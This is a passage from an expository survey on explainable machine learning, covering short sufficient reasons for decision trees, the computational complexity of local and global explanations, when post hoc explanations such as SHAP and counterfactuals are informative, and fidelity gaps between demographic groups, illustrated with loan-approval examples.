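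When even the irreducible reason is too long, it can be shortened only by accepting some risk of error. In *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) look for the smallest set of features that fixes the prediction with at least a chosen probability, instead of with certainty. Suppose each warning sign appears independently in 1% of applications. Knowing that five particular signs are absent then makes it 95% likely that the lender won't flag the application, so the explanation can list five features instead of ten. But most applications have no warning signs, so the probability is already about 90% with no features at all. A short explanation can therefore reach a high probability while telling the applicant very little.

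### Training models to give short explanations

Shortening paths afterwards leaves the tree as it is. A lender can also train the tree so that the explanations people actually receive are short. Souza, Cicalese and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, define the explanation size of a leaf as the number of different features on the path to it. A tree's average explanation size is then

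Σ w(ℓ) · expl(ℓ), summed over all leaves ℓ,

where expl(ℓ) is the explanation size of the leaf and w(ℓ) is the total weight of the inputs that reach it. If w(ℓ) is the share of applicants at the leaf, a rare leaf with a long explanation adds little.

The measure treats repeated tests on one feature as a single condition. The twelve-test path in the savings example has an explanation size of only 2, because an officer can merge the tests into "savings between $10,000 and $11,000, loan between $11,000 and $12,000". Whether the path is as easy to understand as two conditions depends on whether the officer sees the merged version or has to trace all twelve tests.

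Souza and colleagues compared their algorithm, SER-DT, with CART, a standard way to train decision trees. On one dataset, the two trees had the same size and similar accuracy. Each had a leaf for the same class that covered about 11,500 training examples. The rule for the CART leaf used three features, while the rule for the SER-DT leaf gave a range for one. Over 20 datasets, SER-DT was about as accurate as CART. Its explanations were much shorter, and its average depth was lower by a smaller margin.

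Using fewer features could mean testing each one many more times, but Souza and colleagues prove a limit on the depth this requires. For any dataset that a tree can classify perfectly, some tree has the smallest possible worst-case explanation size and a depth of at most 2d + log₂ n, where d is the smallest possible depth and n is the number of examples. If d is 6 and n is 1,000, the limit is about 22 tests, which is still a lot for someone tracing paths by hand. They also prove that for some datasets, no tree is best on both measures, so a lender may have to decide whether its officers will read merged conditions or follow tests. *Decision trees with short explainable rules* (Cicalese and Laber, 2025) restates these guarantees.

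A lender can also use the weights to choose whose explanations to shorten. If it gives refused applicants more weight than approved ones, training will favour trees with short explanations for refusals, which are probably the explanations people ask for.

*Succinct Explanations With Cascading Decision Trees* (2020) designs the model to give shorter explanations for positive classifications. It replaces one large tree with a sequence of small ones and stops as soon as one of them gives a positive classification. The user sees only the path through that tree. The earlier trees can be left out because a positive result from any of them would have led to the same output. Explanations for positive classifications became more than 40% shorter than with a standard tree. Negative classifications can't be shortened this way because they depend on every tree in the sequence. This may be a sensible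 trade-off when a positive classification means a refusal.

Trees aren't always the best form for short reasons, either. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least three of five conditions. Every decision has a sufficient reason with three features, either three conditions the applicant meets or three they don't. But Cooper and colleagues point out that any tree for this rule must have a path that tests all five. They propose another family of rule-based models, nested k-DNFs, in which both approvals and refusals always have reasons of at most k features. In their experiments, these models were competitive with trees in accuracy.

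They also prove a link between local and global explanations. If every decision of a model with yes-or-no features has a reason of at most k features, then 2kᵏ reasons are enough to explain all of its decisions. For k = 3 that is 54, so a lender could print them all on a page or two. For k = 5 the limit is 6,250, which is too many to read. The reasons for individual applicants therefore give a readable overview of the whole model only if they are very short.

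### What user studies have found since

Early user studies mostly compared types of model, with mixed results. In one study described by Souza and colleagues, 100 computer science students judged trees easier to understand than rules. In another, business students did better with decision tables than with trees or rules. A survey of 69 people was more relevant to individual inputs, because the most important factor was how deep people had to go in the tree to answer a particular question. This fits the results for trees in the experiment by Slack and colleagues, but they also cite six experiments with unordered rules, each with 150 people, in which complexity slowed people down but had no significant effect on accuracy.

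Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, gave 340 people a small tree, a set of linear weights or a mixture of the two. Each explanation imitated a neural network that classified mushrooms or wines from six features. Participants predicted the network's output for 40 inputs, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. The explanations agreed with the network on 90% of the inputs, so someone who followed them perfectly would have scored 90%.

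On the mushroom data, people who could see the explanation scored 79% with the tree and 66% with the weights. On the wine data, people working from memory scored 64% with the tree and 72% with the weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the tree's success with mushrooms partly to less linear relationships in the data. So the advantage Slack and colleagues found for trees holds only in some settings. It can disappear when people have to remember the model, since recalling a path means recalling every feature and threshold on it.

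Trees of depth 3 were not significantly harder than trees of depth 2. This hardly contradicts the earlier finding about path length, which came from a much wider range of lengths, since the example tree had paths of five and ten tests. The study excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so ordinary users might do worse.

After making their predictions, participants had to change one feature to flip the network's output. For wine, they succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% with the tree, so a path that is short enough to follow may still be a poor guide to getting a different decision. This task is harder than the second one in the experiment by Slack and colleagues, where participants only had to say what a given change would do, and it is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know.

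The study also casts doubt on the idea that linear models are equally easy to understand for every input. In interviews with 24 students beforehand, many estimated the sum mainly from the largest contributions instead of calculating it. One said that deciding was hard when the total was close to zero. Bin Rawshan and colleagues built this into a model of how people reason, which measures how clear a case is by dividing the absolute value of the total by the sum of the absolute values of its terms. The result is 1 if every term has the same sign and 0 if the terms cancel out.

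The lender's scorecard (income in thousands plus twice the years in the job, minus the debt ratio and ten per late payment) shows how much this can vary. Counting the pass mark of 25 as a term of −25, three applicants compare as follows:

| Applicant | Total | Sum of sizes | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000, ten years in the job, 10% debt ratio, no late payments | 75 | 145 | 0.52 |
| $28,000, six years, 20%, one late payment | −15 | 95 | 0.16 |
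| $45,000, four years, 27%, no late payments | 1 | 105 | 0.01 |

An officer who does the sums exactly does the same work in all three cases, but one who estimates will find the $90,000 applicant easy and will be close to guessing on the last one. For the officer who estimates, the scorecard is therefore input-dependent, even though its number of steps never changes. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from the interviews and the reasoning model's close match to participants' average accuracy across twelve experimental conditions.

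If it is right, scorecards and trees can be hard to understand for the same applicants. In the savings example, the tree needed the most tests for applicants whose savings almost matched the loan, and the scorecard's result is hardest to estimate for those close to the pass mark. Applicants who narrowly miss approval are presumably also among the most likely to contest the decision.

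## Whether one prediction or the whole model is harder to explain by computation

An applicant who narrowly misses approval will probably want the shortest correct reason, and software usually has to find it. How long that takes depends on the type of model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used this difference to compare model classes in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They pick a question about predictions, such as "what is the smallest set of features that guarantees this output?", and call one class more interpretable than another if answering the question is a strictly easier kind of computing problem for models in the first class. They don't claim that this is the right notion of interpretability, since most definitions refer to people. They wanted to see whether they could prove anything that matches common beliefs, such as that linear models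 are more interpretable than deep neural networks.

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) extended earlier questions about single predictions to whole models. For decision trees and neural networks, they found that the smallest sufficient reason is easier to find for the whole model than for one prediction.

### Sufficient reasons for one input and for all inputs

The sufficient reasons in the earlier examples are local, because each fixes the output for a single input x. A set of features S is a global sufficient reason if it fixes the output for every x. If (x_S; z) stands for an input that takes the features in S from x and all the others from z, the condition is

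f(x_S; z) = f(x),

for every z in the local case, and for every x and every z in the global case. A global sufficient reason therefore names features but no values. Anyone who knows an applicant's values on those features has enough information to determine the decision.

Suppose a lender looks at savings if an applicant is self-employed and at income if not. Let x₁ mean "self-employed", x₂ "savings over $10,000" and x₃ "income over $30,000", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The lender's rule is "if x₁ then x₂, else x₃".

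A self-employed applicant with enough savings and enough income is the input (1, 1, 1), and the lender approves. Being self-employed with enough savings is a sufficient reason, because income then makes no difference. Having enough savings and enough income is also a sufficient reason, because the applicant passes whichever test applies. No single feature is sufficient. Each of the other seven inputs also has a sufficient reason with two features and none with one.

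The only global sufficient reason is the set of all three features. Income determines the outcome for employees, savings determine it for self-employed people, and employment status determines it for anyone with enough income or enough savings but not both.

### What P, NP, coNP and the second level mean

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an efficient algorithm can answer. Checking every combination of yes-or-no features isn't efficient, because each extra feature doubles the work. At a billion combinations per second, checking them all takes about 13 days for 50 features and about 40 trillion years for 100.

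NP contains the questions for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check efficiently, even if the proof is hard to find. One example is whether a decision tree's prediction has a sufficient reason with at most three features. The features themselves are the proof, since a computer can quickly check them against the tree.

For questions in coNP, a "no" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. One such question is whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason for a neural network's decision. A single input that has the same values for those features but gets a different output proves that the set is not sufficient.

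The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains harder questions, such as whether a neural network's decision has a sufficient reason with at most three features. Naming the right features no longer gives a proof that a computer can check efficiently, because checking that they are sufficient is itself a coNP question.

A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other question in it. The hardness results below assume that these classes are different, as researchers widely believe.

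### The results for three types of model

Finding the smallest sufficient reason involves searching through possible sets of features and checking whether a set is sufficient. The table shows how hard it is to check one set and to find the smallest sufficient one, for models with yes-or-no features. The local results come from Barceló and colleagues, and the global results come from Bassan, Amir and Katz.

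| Model | Check a local reason | Find the smallest local reason | Check a global reason | Find the smallest global reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | P | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | P | NP-complete | P | P |
| Neural network | coNP-complete | complete for the second level | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

In a linear model, ranking the features is enough to explain one prediction. Suppose a scorecard gives six points for a steady job, four for savings, four for owning a home and one for being an existing customer, and the lender approves at eight. For an applicant with all four, the software adds the largest contributions first and counts the rest as zero. The job alone gives six points, which is too few, but adding savings brings the total to ten, so the job and the savings are a smallest sufficient reason for approval.

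For the whole scorecard, the software must check whether each feature ever makes a difference. The point for existing customers makes a difference only if the other features can add up to exactly seven. They can't, because six, four and four are all even, so the smallest global reason leaves that feature out. With many features and arbitrary weights, this becomes the subset-sum problem, a classic hard problem that asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total.

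For a tree, it is easy to check whether a set of features is a local or global reason. To check a local reason, the software looks for a leaf that has the opposite output and is consistent with the fixed values. To check a global reason, it compares pairs of leaves with different outputs and checks that the paths to them disagree on some feature in the set. A tree with 64 leaves has at most 2,016 pairs. The local task is hard because it requires a search, and 20 features have more than a million subsets.

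With a neural network, checking is hard for both local and global explanations, but searching adds difficulty only for local ones. A global explanation needs about one check per feature. Programs called neural network verifiers can do these checks, although each may take a long time.

### Why the global search is easier

The global search is easy because there is only one minimal sufficient reason. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. Software can always find a minimal reason by starting with all the features and dropping them one at a time, as long as the remaining ones are still sufficient. For a single prediction, the reason it finds depends on the order in which it drops the features.

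Suppose a lender approves anyone who either has a guarantor or meets all of nine other conditions. For an applicant who qualifies both ways, dropping the nine conditions first leaves the guarantor as the whole reason, while dropping the guarantor first leaves a reason made up of all nine conditions, none of which can be dropped.

A single prediction can also have a huge number of minimal sufficient reasons. If a lender approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions, any 10 of them are a minimal sufficient reason for approving an applicant who meets all 20, which makes 184,756 reasons. Bassan, Amir and Katz use the general form of this example to show that the number can grow exponentially with the number of features.

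They also prove that a model has only one minimal global sufficient reason. If two sets of features S and T are both global sufficient reasons, so is their overlap. If two applicants, Ann and Ben, have the same values on every feature that S and T share, a third applicant can match Ann on all of S and Ben on all of T. The third applicant gets the same decision as Ann because they match on S, and the same decision as Ben because they match on T. Ann and Ben therefore get the same decision, even if they differ on every other feature. If S and T were two different minimal reasons, their overlap would be a smaller sufficient reason, so neither would be minimal.

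Dropping features one at a time therefore always leads to the same global reason, and this is also the smallest. It consists of exactly those features that can change the output on their own for at least one input. (The proof assumes that every combination of values is possible. If the lender recorded income in both dollars and euros, either column would do, and there would be two minimal global reasons.)

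### How local and global reasons are connected

A contrastive reason for a decision is a set of features whose values can be changed to flip the decision. A global sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason for every input. Otherwise, a decision could flip without any change to the features that supposedly determine it.

A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each set in the collection. Bassan, Amir and Katz show that the smallest global sufficient reason is the smallest hitting set of all the local contrastive reasons. In their example, the contrastive reasons are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. No single feature appears in all three, but {2, 4} shares a feature with each.

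This example shows what a hitting set is, but its three sets can't be the full list for a real model. The global reason has to be unique, and {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6} are equally good hitting sets. If changing features 1 and 2 together flips a decision, changing one after the other must flip it at one of the two steps. So either feature 1 or feature 2 alone is a contrastive reason for some input, and the full list would have to include it.

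Conversely, the smallest hitting set of all the local sufficient reasons is the smallest set of features that someone could change to flip any decision. For the rule "if x₁ then x₂, else x₃", the smallest local sufficient reasons are the three possible pairs, and any two features hit all of them. Someone who can change any two of the three features can therefore flip any decision.

### Allowing some error

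Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, extend the comparison to reasons that only have to be right with a chosen probability. They use the same scores as Koriche and Bounia. The local score is the chance that a matching applicant gets the same decision, and the global score is the average of that chance over all applicants.

Suppose that each of the three facts in the lender's rule is true of half the applicants, independently of the others. The scores are then as follows:

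| Features in the set | Score for the applicant (1, 1, 1) | Global score |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Income and employment status | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Income and savings | 1 | 0.75 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Adding employment status to income lowers this applicant's score from 0.75 to 0.5, because income doesn't count for someone self-employed. It also raises the global score from 0.625 to 0.75. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that an extra feature can never lower the global score, for any model.

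This lets software find a minimal global reason by dropping features one at a time until dropping any other would push the score below the required level. Dropping several at once can't help, because that would lower the score at least as much as dropping any one of them. For a single prediction, dropping two features together might be acceptable even when dropping either one alone isn't, so the same method can stop too early.

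If the features are independent, the method finds a minimal global reason for a decision tree in polynomial time, whereas the local task is NP-hard. If the software calculates the scores on a fixed dataset, the method is also efficient for any model that is quick to run, including a neural network, but the local task is still NP-hard for neural networks.

Minimal reasons are no longer unique, so a minimal reason isn't necessarily the smallest. In the example, all three pairs of features have a global score of 0.75, so a lender that required 0.75 would have three minimal reasons. For a fixed dataset with independent features, Bassan, Huang and Katz show that an efficient algorithm can find a global reason at most a constant factor larger than the smallest. That factor depends on the dataset and on how the features interact, so it may be large. For a single prediction, they prove that no efficient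 algorithm can guarantee any such bound, even if the dataset has only one record.

Koriche and Bounia object that a fixed dataset covers a negligible part of the input space when there are many features. With 40 yes-or-no features, a million records cover at most about one combination in a million, so a reason that scores well on the dataset may not reflect how features interact elsewhere. Their algorithm chooses new inputs and runs the model on them. With high probability, it finds a global reason of at most k features whose score is close to the best possible. It works for any model with independent features, but its running time grows exponentially with k, so it is practical only for short explanations.

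### Whether the hard cases turn up in practice

These complexity classes describe the hardest cases as models grow without limit, but a tree that people can read is small. In a tree with 20 features and a depth of 5, every decision has a sufficient reason with at most five features, because the features tested along its path are enough to determine it. There are only 21,699 sets of one to five features, and a computer can check them all almost instantly.

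The hardness of explaining a whole linear model also depends on conditions that many scorecards don't meet. A scorecard with 30 yes-or-no features, each worth a whole number of points up to 100, has more than a billion feature combinations but at most 3,001 possible totals, so software can work through the totals instead. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove a related result in *Additive Models Explained* for models that add up a separate term for each feature. When each feature has only a few possible values, rounding the weights makes some otherwise intractable explanations feasible, including SHAP values for a classifier.

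Continuous features may remove the difficulty altogether. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz show that a continuous feature is redundant in such a model only if its term is always zero. For a linear model, the smallest global reason would then be every feature with a nonzero weight. This conflicts with an appendix in which Bassan, Amir and Katz extend their hardness result for linear models to continuous inputs. The later result, by Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, seems right, at least for a model that approves some applicants and refuses others. Some applicants will be so close to the pass mark that a tiny change in any feature with a nonzero weight can reverse the decision.

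The difficulty is more serious for neural networks, but researchers have found ways to reduce it. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) calculate bounds on a network's output and use them to discard features that can't affect the prediction. Their method works on large networks, but its explanations may not be minimal, and they measure how far from minimal an explanation could be. Another option is to restrict the network's structure. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) finds that the smallest sufficient reasons become tractable to compute for networks in which few features interact and the interacting groups overlap little.

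In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) avoid the worst case by aiming to explain most inputs instead of all of them. Their algorithm follows the input's path through a decision tree that approximates the model, without building the rest of the tree. It then tests whether the features on that path determine the output with high probability, and returns nothing if they don't. The guarantee on the explanation's size depends on how short the model's sufficient reasons are on average.

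*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) objects that an average guarantee isn't enough for local explanations, which should have one for every input. For a lender, each application the algorithm fails on lowers coverage. The average guarantee also assumes that every combination of yes-or-no features is equally likely, which is unrealistic for loan applicants.

### Explanations that are easy to find but hard to use

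The results for trees suggest that a whole tree is easier to explain than a single decision. This would probably surprise a loan officer, since anyone can read off the path that led to a decision. Explaining a single decision is hard only because the task asks for the *smallest* reason.

The global task is easy partly because the answer only has to list the relevant features. For the lender's rule, these are employment status, savings and income, which an applicant could have guessed from the form. The list doesn't show which values lead to approval or when each feature matters. Bassan, Huang and Katz note that an exact global reason often includes nearly every feature, because it can leave out only those that never affect anyone's result. For a tree with 200 relevant features, the global reason would be quick to compute but too long to be useful.

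The opposite can happen too. If a neural network's decisions depended only on income, its global reason would be a single word, but a verifier could take a very long time to prove that no other input matters. A model's explanation can therefore take little time to read but a long time to compute, or the reverse.

Exact local reasons can also be too long. Blanc and colleagues point out that a single feature may determine an output with 99% probability even though the only exact sufficient reason is the entire input. But *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* notes that the shortest explanation that allows a small error is hard even to approximate for trees and neural networks. In the worst case, efficient algorithms can't guarantee an explanation much shorter than a list of every feature.

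For inputs of varying length, such as text, a sufficient reason may not exist. With a fixed list of features, the whole input is always a sufficient reason for its own output. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) considers explanations that pick out part of a text or a molecule. Such a part is sufficient only if everything that contains it gets the same label. The review "great" is positive, but "not great" contains it and is negative, so even the whole of the first review isn't a sufficient reason for its label.

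This kind of conflict appeared in nine of the ten datasets examined. In a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, 14% of the molecules were part of a molecule with a different label. Sufficient reasons can therefore cover at most 86% of the molecules for any classifier that reproduces those labels, however much computing time is available.

Which type of model is easier to explain also depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues found that linear models are easier than trees when the task is to find the smallest sufficient reason, but harder when the task is to count how many inputs with certain values would get a positive output. Local and global explanations can also be equally hard to compute, as Bassan, Amir and Katz show for counting in each of the three types of model.

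A refused applicant may care most about how few features they would have to change to get approved. With yes-or-no features, software can answer this efficiently for both trees and linear models, but for neural networks the question is NP-complete. It probably gets harder as networks get deeper. Under a further assumption about complexity classes, and with limits on the precision of the weights, Barceló and colleagues prove that the question is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

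## How well post hoc explanations fit different inputs and different people

Even when software can compute an explanation quickly, a reader may learn nothing from it about the model beyond the prediction itself. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) developed a mathematical test for this problem in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They suspected that a model must be simple if it has useful local explanations for every input.

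### What an explanation adds to a prediction

Suppose a loan applicant knows only that the lender's model belongs to some set of possible models, such as all decision trees of depth at most 3. Once she learns the model's prediction for her, she can rule out every model that would have given her a different one. An explanation lets her also rule out every model that would have come with a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the set of models left after it is less complex than the set left after the prediction alone, which is a stronger condition than being smaller.

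Rademacher complexity measures how well the models in a set can match random labels. Each randomly drawn input gets the label "approve" (+1) or "refuse" (−1) by coin toss. The model in the set that best matches these labels is scored by the average of label times output, and the complexity is the average of this score over all draws and coin tosses. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the complexity is 1 for a set that can match any labels and 0 for a set with only one model, because that model's matches and mismatches cancel out on average.

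Suppose the lender records only whether an applicant has a steady job and whether they have savings. All four kinds of applicant are equally common, and the model could be any rule. An applicant with neither is refused. That settles the output for one kind of applicant and leaves three open, so the complexity with one random input is 3/4. If she then learns that she would have been approved with a steady job, only two kinds are open and the complexity falls to 1/2, so this explanation is informative.

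Now suppose the lender instead records exact amounts of income and savings. Learning that the model would approve one particular combination reveals its output only for that combination. The chance that a random applicant has exactly those amounts is practically zero, so the complexity doesn't change. Most of the negative results work roughly this way.

The tree example shows why shrinking the set of possible models isn't enough. A tree's output is constant within each leaf, so its slope is zero for practically every applicant. Telling an applicant that the slope is zero rules out only the trees with a threshold exactly at her values, and the remaining trees can match random labels just as well as before. An explanation can also have perfect fidelity and rule out nothing, as in "the model refused you because its output was 'refuse'".

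### Which explanations pass the test

Günther and colleagues apply the test to SHAP, gradients, anchors and counterfactuals. A gradient lists the slope of the output with respect to each feature. An anchor is a rule such as "income under $30,000 and at least one late payment", together with the share of matching inputs that get the same decision. A counterfactual is an input that gets the opposite decision.

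| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | slopes and curvature have known limits, or slopes have a known limit and the explanation comes with a guarantee that it changes slowly nearby |
| SHAP | a tree of any depth | the tree has a known depth limit |
| Anchor | a tree of any depth, when the rule has exceptions | the tree has a known depth limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
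| Counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any differentiable function | the tree has a known depth limit, or the counterfactual is provably the nearest one |

The gradient fails because someone can change any differentiable function in a tiny neighbourhood of the applicant to give it the required slope there. Random inputs almost never fall in that neighbourhood, so the function matches their labels as well as before. Limiting the function's curvature prevents this, because the slope at one input then constrains the output at nearby inputs. Limiting the slope alone is not enough, since it could still change abruptly.

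SHAP's failure is more surprising because SHAP is less local. Subtracting its contributions from the applicant's output gives the average output, which limits a tree's possible outputs for other inputs if the tree has few leaves, but not if its depth is unlimited. Apart from the overall average, the applicant's SHAP values depend only on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with hers. A tree of unlimited depth can put every random input in a leaf so small that it contains no such inputs, and can then match any labels for the random inputs.

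The same happens with additive models, which sum a separate term for each feature. They are the best case for SHAP, which recovers each term exactly, apart from a constant. But if each term can be a tree of any depth, knowing what an income of $28,000 contributes gives no information about what an income of $28,001 contributes.

Anchors without exceptions and nearest counterfactuals pass because they guarantee the model's output across a whole region of inputs. If the nearest approved input is a certain distance from an applicant, the model must refuse every input closer than that. Practical software doesn't give this guarantee because it stops at the first nearby input it finds with the opposite decision. A sufficient reason can have the same weakness if it is too narrow. "Your income is exactly $28,000" covers almost no other applicants, while "your income is under $30,000" covers a substantial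 share of them.

These two positive results hold even for trees of unlimited depth, so the paper's title is stronger than its theorems. The title of a later version, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, fits them better. The results also concern sets of models rather than individual models, so a tree's explanations can be informative to users who know that it is shallow but not to others.

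### What the user already knows

The negative results assume a user who knows almost nothing about the model, but most applicants know or assume more. Suppose the lender's software finds that its neural network would approve the applicant at an income of $35,000. If she also knows that a higher income never counts against anyone, she can conclude that the network would approve her at $40,000 too. If she knows which direction is better for every feature, she can conclude that it would approve everyone who is at least as good on every feature as she would be with a $35,000 income. The explanation is then informative because she can use it to infer the network's decision for a whole region of inputs. Günther and colleagues don't discuss this case, but the conclusion follows from the reasoning behind their positive results.

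Her reasoning works only if her assumption is true, though. An ordinary neural network might reject some people whose income is unusually high for their age, which would make her conclusion false. A lender could avoid this by training a model in which a higher income never lowers the score, and telling applicants so. Günther and colleagues similarly recommend that developers disclose something about how simple or stable the model is, or explain a region of inputs instead of a single input.

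The applicant may also care about a single point. The test gives no weight to the output at exactly $35,000 and six years in the job, because a random applicant almost never has exactly those values, but she might be able to reach them. An explanation that fails the test can therefore still be useful to her. Its usefulness is limited, because by the time she earns $35,000 she may have been in her job for seven years, and the lender has only told her about six.

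An explanation can be technically informative and still be nearly worthless. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 kinds of applicant. If the model could be any rule at all, a counterfactual that reveals its decision for just one kind counts as informative. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet measure how much information an explanation provides. If the limit on curvature is zero, the model is linear and the gradient reveals all of it. The information disappears as the limit grows, and nobody knows which limits leave enough to be useful. Image classifiers can be accurate with low curvature, so a low limit may not rule out capable models.

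One might object that a local explanation is only meant to account for one decision, not the model's behaviour elsewhere. Günther and colleagues reply that every practical method gets its explanation by running the model on other inputs, and that it is hard to judge an explanation formally in isolation. Their reply seems right for someone auditing a lender, who needs to know how it treats other people, but it is less convincing for an applicant who wants to fix her own loan application.

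Better presentation can't add information that an explanation lacks, even when the lender is honest and the software computes everything exactly. A developer debugging her own network therefore faces the same limits as an applicant who distrusts the lender.

### Why averaging local explanations can mislead

An auditor could average the local explanations for thousands of applicants to get a global explanation, but the global explanation may be wrong even if every local one is right.

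Suppose a model's output is f = x₁ × x₂, where the two features are independent and each ranges evenly from −1 to 1. The slope in x₁ is x₂, which is positive for half of the inputs, negative for the other half, and zero on average. Yet x₁ matters for every input except those where x₂ is exactly zero. SHAP credits each feature with x₁x₂/2, which also averages zero. A lender's model could behave like this if a long borrowing history helped people who had repaid well and hurt people who hadn't.

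The usual remedy is to average absolute values. In this example the average absolute slope is 1/2 and the average absolute SHAP value is 1/8, so x₁ no longer looks irrelevant. But the average doesn't show that x₁ raises the output for some people and lowers it for others.

Taking absolute values doesn't always help either. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example of a function that depends on a feature even though the feature's SHAP value is zero for every input in the data. This is possible because standard SHAP combines features from different people and runs the model on the results. Some of these combinations never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and the model's outputs on them can cancel out the feature's effect on real people.

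Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table separately before calculating the SHAP values. They prove that if a feature's average absolute SHAP value on the shuffled data is small, dropping the feature has little effect on the predictions. The guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation, even when it approximates the true values poorly. The shuffled average is therefore a good basis for dropping a feature, but it describes how the model treats actual applicants less well, because shuffling creates many applicants who couldn't exist.

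An accurate average can also give the wrong impression of individual cases. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, trained a model on US census data to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by average absolute SHAP value, at 0.73, but were among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had an average of 0.43 but were in the top three for 34%. Capital losses ranked eighth by average but second by range, because a few people had extreme values.

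Okeson and colleagues first interviewed ten developers, all of whom used such averages in their work, although some knew the drawbacks. Seven of them then looked at rankings by average, range, range without outliers, and frequency in the top three. As intended, they became less sure that they understood the model. One noticed a group of patients in a health dataset with impossibly low blood pressure. Several worried that comparing four rankings would take too long.

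### Fidelity gaps between groups

Average fidelity can also hide differences between people. For example, most of a summary tree's errors may involve people who have just changed jobs. Two studies from 2022 looked for gaps in fidelity between groups defined by sex or race.

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, used data on German loan applicants, school students and US defendants. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset and explained the predictions with six methods, including LIME and SHAP. They compared the explanations across groups of people on fidelity, stability (whether similar inputs get similar explanations), consistency (whether repeating the method gives the same explanation) and length. They found a statistically significant difference in 30 of 162 comparisons.

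Chance alone would probably make about five of the 162 comparisons significant. The usual 5% threshold implies about eight, but each comparison used only five random splits of the data, and the largest p-value below 0.05 that such a test can normally give is 0.032. The 30 significant results are therefore more than chance would predict. But Dai and colleagues report no correction for the number of tests, and no single result could pass a strict one. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0003, and the smallest that five splits can give is about 0.008. The splits also reuse the same people, so a chance difference in one dataset could appear in all five splits.

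The pattern across models is stronger evidence than any single comparison. The main measure of fidelity is how much the prediction changes when noise is added to every feature outside the explanation's top five. On this measure, 7 of the 11 significant gaps involved the neural network, and the gaps that weren't significant also tended to be wider for the network.

A second measure of fidelity, which applies only to logistic regression, counts how many of the five features with the largest weights appear in the explanation's top five. SHAP showed a significant gap between groups on the loan data. This measure is harder to interpret because SHAP contributions depend on how far a person's values are from the average as well as on the weights, so two groups can correctly have different top fives under the same model.

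Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured fidelity as agreement with the model's output. They used four datasets, two types of model and four explanation methods. Two of the methods were local (LIME and SHAP). The other two were global, a small decision tree and an additive model. These are the gaps for LIME explanations of a neural network, in percentage points:

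| Prediction | Groups | Worst group, below the overall average | Average difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns over $50,000 | two, by sex | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Passes the bar exam | five, by race | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Dies in intensive care | two, by sex | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffends | two, by race | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Balagopalan and colleagues summarise these results as gaps of up to 7% between groups and up to 21% below average for disadvantaged groups. The 7% figure is for a different measure, AUROC, which measures how well the explanation ranks people the model classifies as positive above those it classifies as negative. On simple agreement, the gap between the sexes in the income data was almost three times as large. For logistic regression, LIME's gaps in agreement were at most 2.4 points, presumably because a linear explanation fits a linear model well.

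The smaller group doesn't always get the worse explanations. In the income data, the worst group was 6.9 points below average and 20.6 points below the other group. With two groups, this is possible only if the worst group makes up about two-thirds of the people, which in this dataset means men. A likely reason is that the network rarely predicts a high income for women, so an explanation that nearly always gives "no" for them will nearly always agree with it. High fidelity for a group may therefore mean only that the network makes the same prediction for nearly everyone in it.

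SHAP had no gaps when it used the same features as the model. This is expected, because SHAP contributions add up to the model's output by construction. The measure doesn't show whether those contributions are divided sensibly among the features. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to keep explanations short. LIME's gaps also grew with fewer features.

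Fidelity gaps can conceal discrimination. Suppose a network approves 50% of men and 40% of women, and a summary tree approves 50% of men and 46% of women. The tree makes a ten-point difference look like a four-point one. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that this distortion equals the difference between the groups' average errors, which here is six points. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this average, so a tree could match the network's approval rates and still get its decisions wrong for many individual women.

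### Attempts to close the gaps

Balagopalan and colleagues tried to make LIME fairer by fitting each local explanation twice. The second fit gives extra weight to the altered copies of the input that the first fit got wrong. For the neural network, this reduced the AUROC gaps on three of the four datasets but not on the reoffending data, and gaps of one or two points remained. For the global tree, they repeated examples from smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This mostly didn't help, and in one case it made the gap substantially larger.

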